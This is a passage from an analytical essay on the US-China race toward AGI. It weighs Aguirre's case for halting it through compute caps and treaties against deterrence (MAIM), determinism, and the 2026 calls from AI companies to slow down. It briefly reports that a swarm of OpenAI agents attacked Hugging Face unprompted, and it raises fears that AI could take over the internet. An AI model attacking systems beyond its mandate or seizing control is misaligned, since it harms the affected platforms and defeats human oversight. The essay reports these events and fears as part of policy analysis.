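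Luong describes the same strategy and adds that the usual Chinese term for AGI, which puts "general" before "artificial", refers in Chinese documents to broadly capable AI without implying human-level intelligence. An official Chinese text that seems to be about pursuing AGI may therefore refer to something more modest. In 2025, by Luong's figures, the American model trained with the most compute, xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

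These facts are better evidence of China's present strategy than of its ambitions. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips, and Chan thinks both its priorities and its limited access to chips and capital have played a part. He notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and he compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. If the chip shortage is holding China back, the country could start racing to build AGI once the shortage ends.

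Some evidence from November 2026 points in that direction. A House committee on China concluded that Beijing wants control of the "full AI stack", from chips to applications, partly to strengthen its military, according to a news agency report, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). China also proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, according to that month's bulletin from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Such rules are hard to reconcile with a strategy of giving models away. Both items suggest that Beijing sees the most advanced AI as a strategic asset, though neither shows that it has decided to build AGI first.

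Another problem with the case for sprinting is that faster American progress also speeds up China, to the extent that China follows by copying. Mahmood accuses Chinese companies and the Communist Party of a growing campaign to steal American AI. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan agrees that this happens but says it cannot fully explain China's progress.

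Talk of a race can also help start one. A public call for an AGI Manhattan Project in an American report gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt that the United States will hold back. In the game at p = 0.5, racing would become their better choice once they thought the chance of American restraint was below one in three.

### Leading, holding back and deterrence

People can support an American lead without believing that China is racing to build AGI. The Atlantic Council (2026) argues that authoritarian states already use AI to tighten control at home and extend their influence abroad, and that the latest models, especially their cybersecurity abilities, make it urgent for the United States to stay ahead. A country with a comfortable lead could also use some of that time to work on safety, which would be hard to do with a rival close behind.

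This is a serious reply to Aguirre, because a careful leader might keep control that a hurried one would lose. But it works only if the leader slows down, and Hegseth's strategy suggests little inclination to do so. It is also an argument for staying ahead, which does not require a sprint to AGI. Chan wants to preserve the American edge partly through export controls on advanced chips, although he warns that these may speed up the development of China's chip industry in the long run.

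The case against racing also holds if loss of control is less certain than Aguirre thinks. Racing could make nuclear war more likely if one side feared the other was about to disarm it, and it would leave safety researchers less time. Winning may also be worth less than the racers expect, since AGI might not let its owner dominate a nuclear-armed loser. In the game, if a lone racer with perfectly obedient AGI got less than 3, it would do better to hold back as long as its rival did.

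Another way to make racing less attractive is to threaten whoever tries it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would watch for attempts to build superintelligence and be ready to sabotage them. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains the hope that nobody would build it until the world was ready. Suppose p = 1 and successful sabotage leaves a lone racer with nothing. If sabotage succeeds more than a quarter of the time, the racer can expect less than 3 and does better to hold back.

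Aguirre thinks the same acts of sabotage would probably start a war, whereas supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to deter rivals. Deterrence depends heavily on whether each side can tell what the other is building. A data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one serving ordinary customers, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake, so a worried government could attack the wrong target or act too late. Mowshowitz also doubts that preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres is clearly a good idea. A government that trusted its own AGI to obey might respond to the threat by hiding the project.

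## Is the race inevitable, and has the public agreed to it?

Aguirre grants that no one in the race can easily drop out while their rivals keep going. But he denies that this makes AGI inevitable, because governments can stop their own companies and can agree with one another to stop. He calls the supposed inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate" in *The choice before us*, the last chapter of Keep the Future Human.

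People who call AGI inevitable may mean that nobody could stop it, or only that nobody will. Aguirre's arguments about chips and past technologies are mostly about whether governments could stop it, while the events of 2026 are better evidence of whether they will.

### Why a halt might be possible

*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that not building powerful general AI is, in a sense, easy, because building it is so difficult and expensive. The only known method is to train neural networks with enormous amounts of computation, which nobody could do by accident or in a garage.

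Very few companies make advanced AI chips. According to Keep the Future Human, one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority, and a few others, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. Aguirre compares the chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce and hard to produce, but he thinks chips are easier to control because controls can be built into them. Phones already contain hardware that makes them useless if stolen. Similar features could reveal where an AI chip is, or stop it working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. A government could then enforce a limit through a handful of companies, without monitoring every programmer.

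*Keep the Future Human* proposes four measures: official accounting of the compute that AI systems use, caps on that compute, stricter liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety rules that tighten as systems become more capable. To prevent superintelligence, at least China and the United States would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build it. A treaty with inspections would then assure each country that the other was complying.

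### Have states given up technologies they wanted?

Aguirre says that humanity has already limited nuclear technology and other means of mass killing, weapons in space, environmentally damaging industrial processes, and eugenics and human bioengineering. States badly wanted some of these technologies but had little interest in others.

One example in Keep the Future Human is that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, although they probably could. But a cloned soldier would take about 18 years to grow up and might fight no better than a well-equipped volunteer. Gene-edited babies also offer a government little advantage over its rivals. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, China imprisoned him and lost nothing by doing so.

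Chlorofluorocarbons are a better precedent. These gases were cheap, effective and profitable in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. It helped that chemical companies could sell substitutes. Tool AI could be a similar substitute for AGI if it provides most of what buyers want.

Missile defence is closer to a military race. The United States and the Soviet Union had both begun to build defences against ballistic missiles when they agreed in 1972 to limit them. Each feared that the other's defences would force it to build more missiles, and each could see the other's large radars and launch sites by satellite. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The ban on biological weapons, also from 1972, went much worse. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, and there were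 no inspectors to detect this.

States have given up useful technologies when they had a substitute, or when they could check on each other and thought restraint was in their interest. AI tools might be a substitute for AGI, and chips might make checking possible. However, none of the earlier technologies promised its owners trillions of dollars a year. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing what they strongly want, and he stresses that armies chose not to make supersoldiers. The precedents therefore support his case only if governments decide they don't want AGI, which depends on whether they think they could control it.

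### The determinist reply

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, made the opposite case in a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*. Its founders argue that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Separate inventors have often made the same invention at about the same time, and civilisations with no contact independently developed farming, cities and writing. The founders expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that only assists them. They conclude that somebody will build it, and that a society can choose only whether to take part or wait for others to build it.

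But many of the famous simultaneous inventions were cheap enough for many people to attempt. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, each needed little more than a workshop. Governments could not have found every such workshop, but they can find the largest data centres. Past simultaneous inventions are also weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Even if it were certain to arrive eventually, a decade's delay could give people time to learn how to control it.

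Better algorithms are a more serious problem for Aguirre because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. He acknowledges this in his footnotes, citing a study in which the computation needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the cost of hardware performance fell by about 30% a year.

Suppose these rates applied to the most capable AI. Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 operations, more than any system had used when he wrote. A system that needs 10^27 operations today would need only about 10^25 in five years, roughly half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Hardware would also be cheaper, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $2 million by then, which thousands of companies could afford.

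Regulators could keep lowering the cap, as Aguirre's plan allows, but they would have to watch more and more machines, eventually including fairly ordinary ones. Chan also warned that American export controls might encourage China to develop its own chip supply chain. If it did, outsiders could no longer enforce a limit by controlling supply. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and may stop being useful, but defends them as a way to gain time. The evidence on compute supports a delay better than a permanent ban. A cap might also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need compute to test them.

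### The calls to slow down in 2026

Aguirre expected that the will to stop would come from intense campaigning or from "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". In 2026 there was a lot of campaigning and a serious incident, though not a disaster.

In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly and publish everything except the models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is now at the project, said it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably would not listen.

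Many people inside the companies were also worried. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary.

Anthropic's chief executive then joined them on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

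Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, which fits Aguirre's view that companies cannot solve this alone.

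Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a pause, including a 2023 open letter from Aguirre's institute, made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. That is a fair point about research, but a pause in 2023 would also have given governments three more years to write rules. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. If an American law were proposed in January 2027 and took as long, it would enter into force in mid-2030.

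Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. President Trump rejected it the next day, blaming "negative forces" for raising fears about "things that won't happen". *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Trump was still opposed after dining with Amodei two weeks later, and that he argued strict regulation could let China overtake the United States. Aguirre had predicted almost exactly this answer in 2025.

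On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump described as "morally binding". It called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but left the companies to police themselves, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

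At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Aguirre had complained in 2025 that AI companies say they favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose any particular rule.

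The AI Futures Project thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a deal. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two, but even that is longer than the lead, which Mahmood put at about seven months. The United States could not slow down that much and stay ahead unless China slowed too. Part of Amodei's answer is to keep restricting China's access to chips.

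By early December, there was no clear sign that any of this had slowed development. The measures that would limit the pace were still proposals, and the evaluators Anthropic had let in could report problems but could not make the company slow down. Congress had not passed any of its bills to regulate the most advanced AI, though Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, thought the issue could come to a head in the next, Democratic-led Congress. Governments had not agreed on international "red lines" for AI either, although an appeal from more than 200 prominent people, launched at the UN General Assembly, had urged them to do so by the end of 2026.

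The year's events fit Aguirre's claim that the outcome depends on governments. The heads of four leading developers said they would support slowing down together, and the American president refused. His refusal was a decision that a later president or Congress could make differently, even if determinists can reply that they expected it.

### What does the public want?

Aguirre also argues that the companies racing to build AGI are acting against the public's wishes. He writes in Keep the Future Human that "overwhelming majorities" want developers to go more slowly and carefully, and do not want to be replaced by AI smarter than they are. He complains that the discussion has "sidelined" nearly all of humanity, and says that a decision this momentous and irreversible belongs to "humanity as a whole".

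This is an argument about consent, although Aguirre does not call it that. His institute came closer in October 2025, when it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

The institute's own poll that autumn supports him. Of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who would never accept superhuman AI and people who would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable, and it is easy to agree that a dangerous technology should be proven safe first. The poll is good evidence that Americans want precautions, but weaker evidence that they would accept the downsides of waiting.

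In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to weigh AI safety against speed, in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project. This group, founded by Eric Schmidt, wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so it had no obvious reason to favour a slowdown. 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Aguirre could cite the support for rules, and Trump could cite the support for staying ahead. In the question about rules, Gallup did not ask what people would choose if slowing down meant losing the lead.

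The Pew Research Center, which takes no position on AI policy, surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The survey shows unease about AI in general, but someone worried about fake videos or cheating at school may have no view on AGI.

Together, the polls make it hard to argue that Americans support racing without safeguards. They do not show that most Americans want to give up AGI permanently. Aguirre does not ask for that either, and would allow AGI after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety. The polls also cannot show what humanity as a whole wants, because Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

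### Does using AI mean accepting the risk?

People who use a chatbot do not thereby accept the risk from a much more powerful system that the company may build with their money. More than a billion people use AI, many of them by choice, but they are accepting only that product, with its price and its faults. Similarly, airline passengers accept the risk of a crash when they buy a ticket, but the people living under the flight path have not agreed to it.

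Giving up AI would not protect a person from that risk either, because development would continue as before if one user in a billion quit. Widespread use shows that people value the AI they have, which fits Aguirre's view that they want useful tools.

A better objection is that elected governments permit AI development. American voters chose a president who openly opposes slowing down, and they can choose someone else. Democracies settle most questions about technology this way, and polls cannot overrule an election. However, the other 96% of humanity cannot vote in American elections, and they would share the risk if a company in California lost control of a superintelligence. People in China cannot vote out their government if it decides to race.

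Aguirre's appeal to humanity as a whole would be impossible to satisfy if it meant a world vote, but he also points to aviation and medicine, where the public relies on regulators who can keep a dangerous product off the market or ground an unsafe aircraft. The White House accord gave no American agency that power over AI. It may seem unfair to demand a referendum on AGI when nobody held one on electricity or the internet. But people could correct mistakes with electricity one at a time, whereas Aguirre thinks nobody could take back an uncontrollable superintelligence.

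Stopping would also impose a choice on people who had not agreed to it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AGI would bring cures sooner, some people would die because of the delay. Aguirre calls slower medical progress "a real cost", but argues that humanity can still build AGI later if it waits. That is true, but AGI would then come too late for the people who die in the meantime.

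Aguirre's own plan would also begin without a decision by humanity as a whole. In his example, the American executive branch first asks companies, on national security grounds, to pause their largest training runs, and talks with other countries come afterwards. The rest of the world would have no more say in that pause than it has in the race. His best defence is that a later government could lift the pause.
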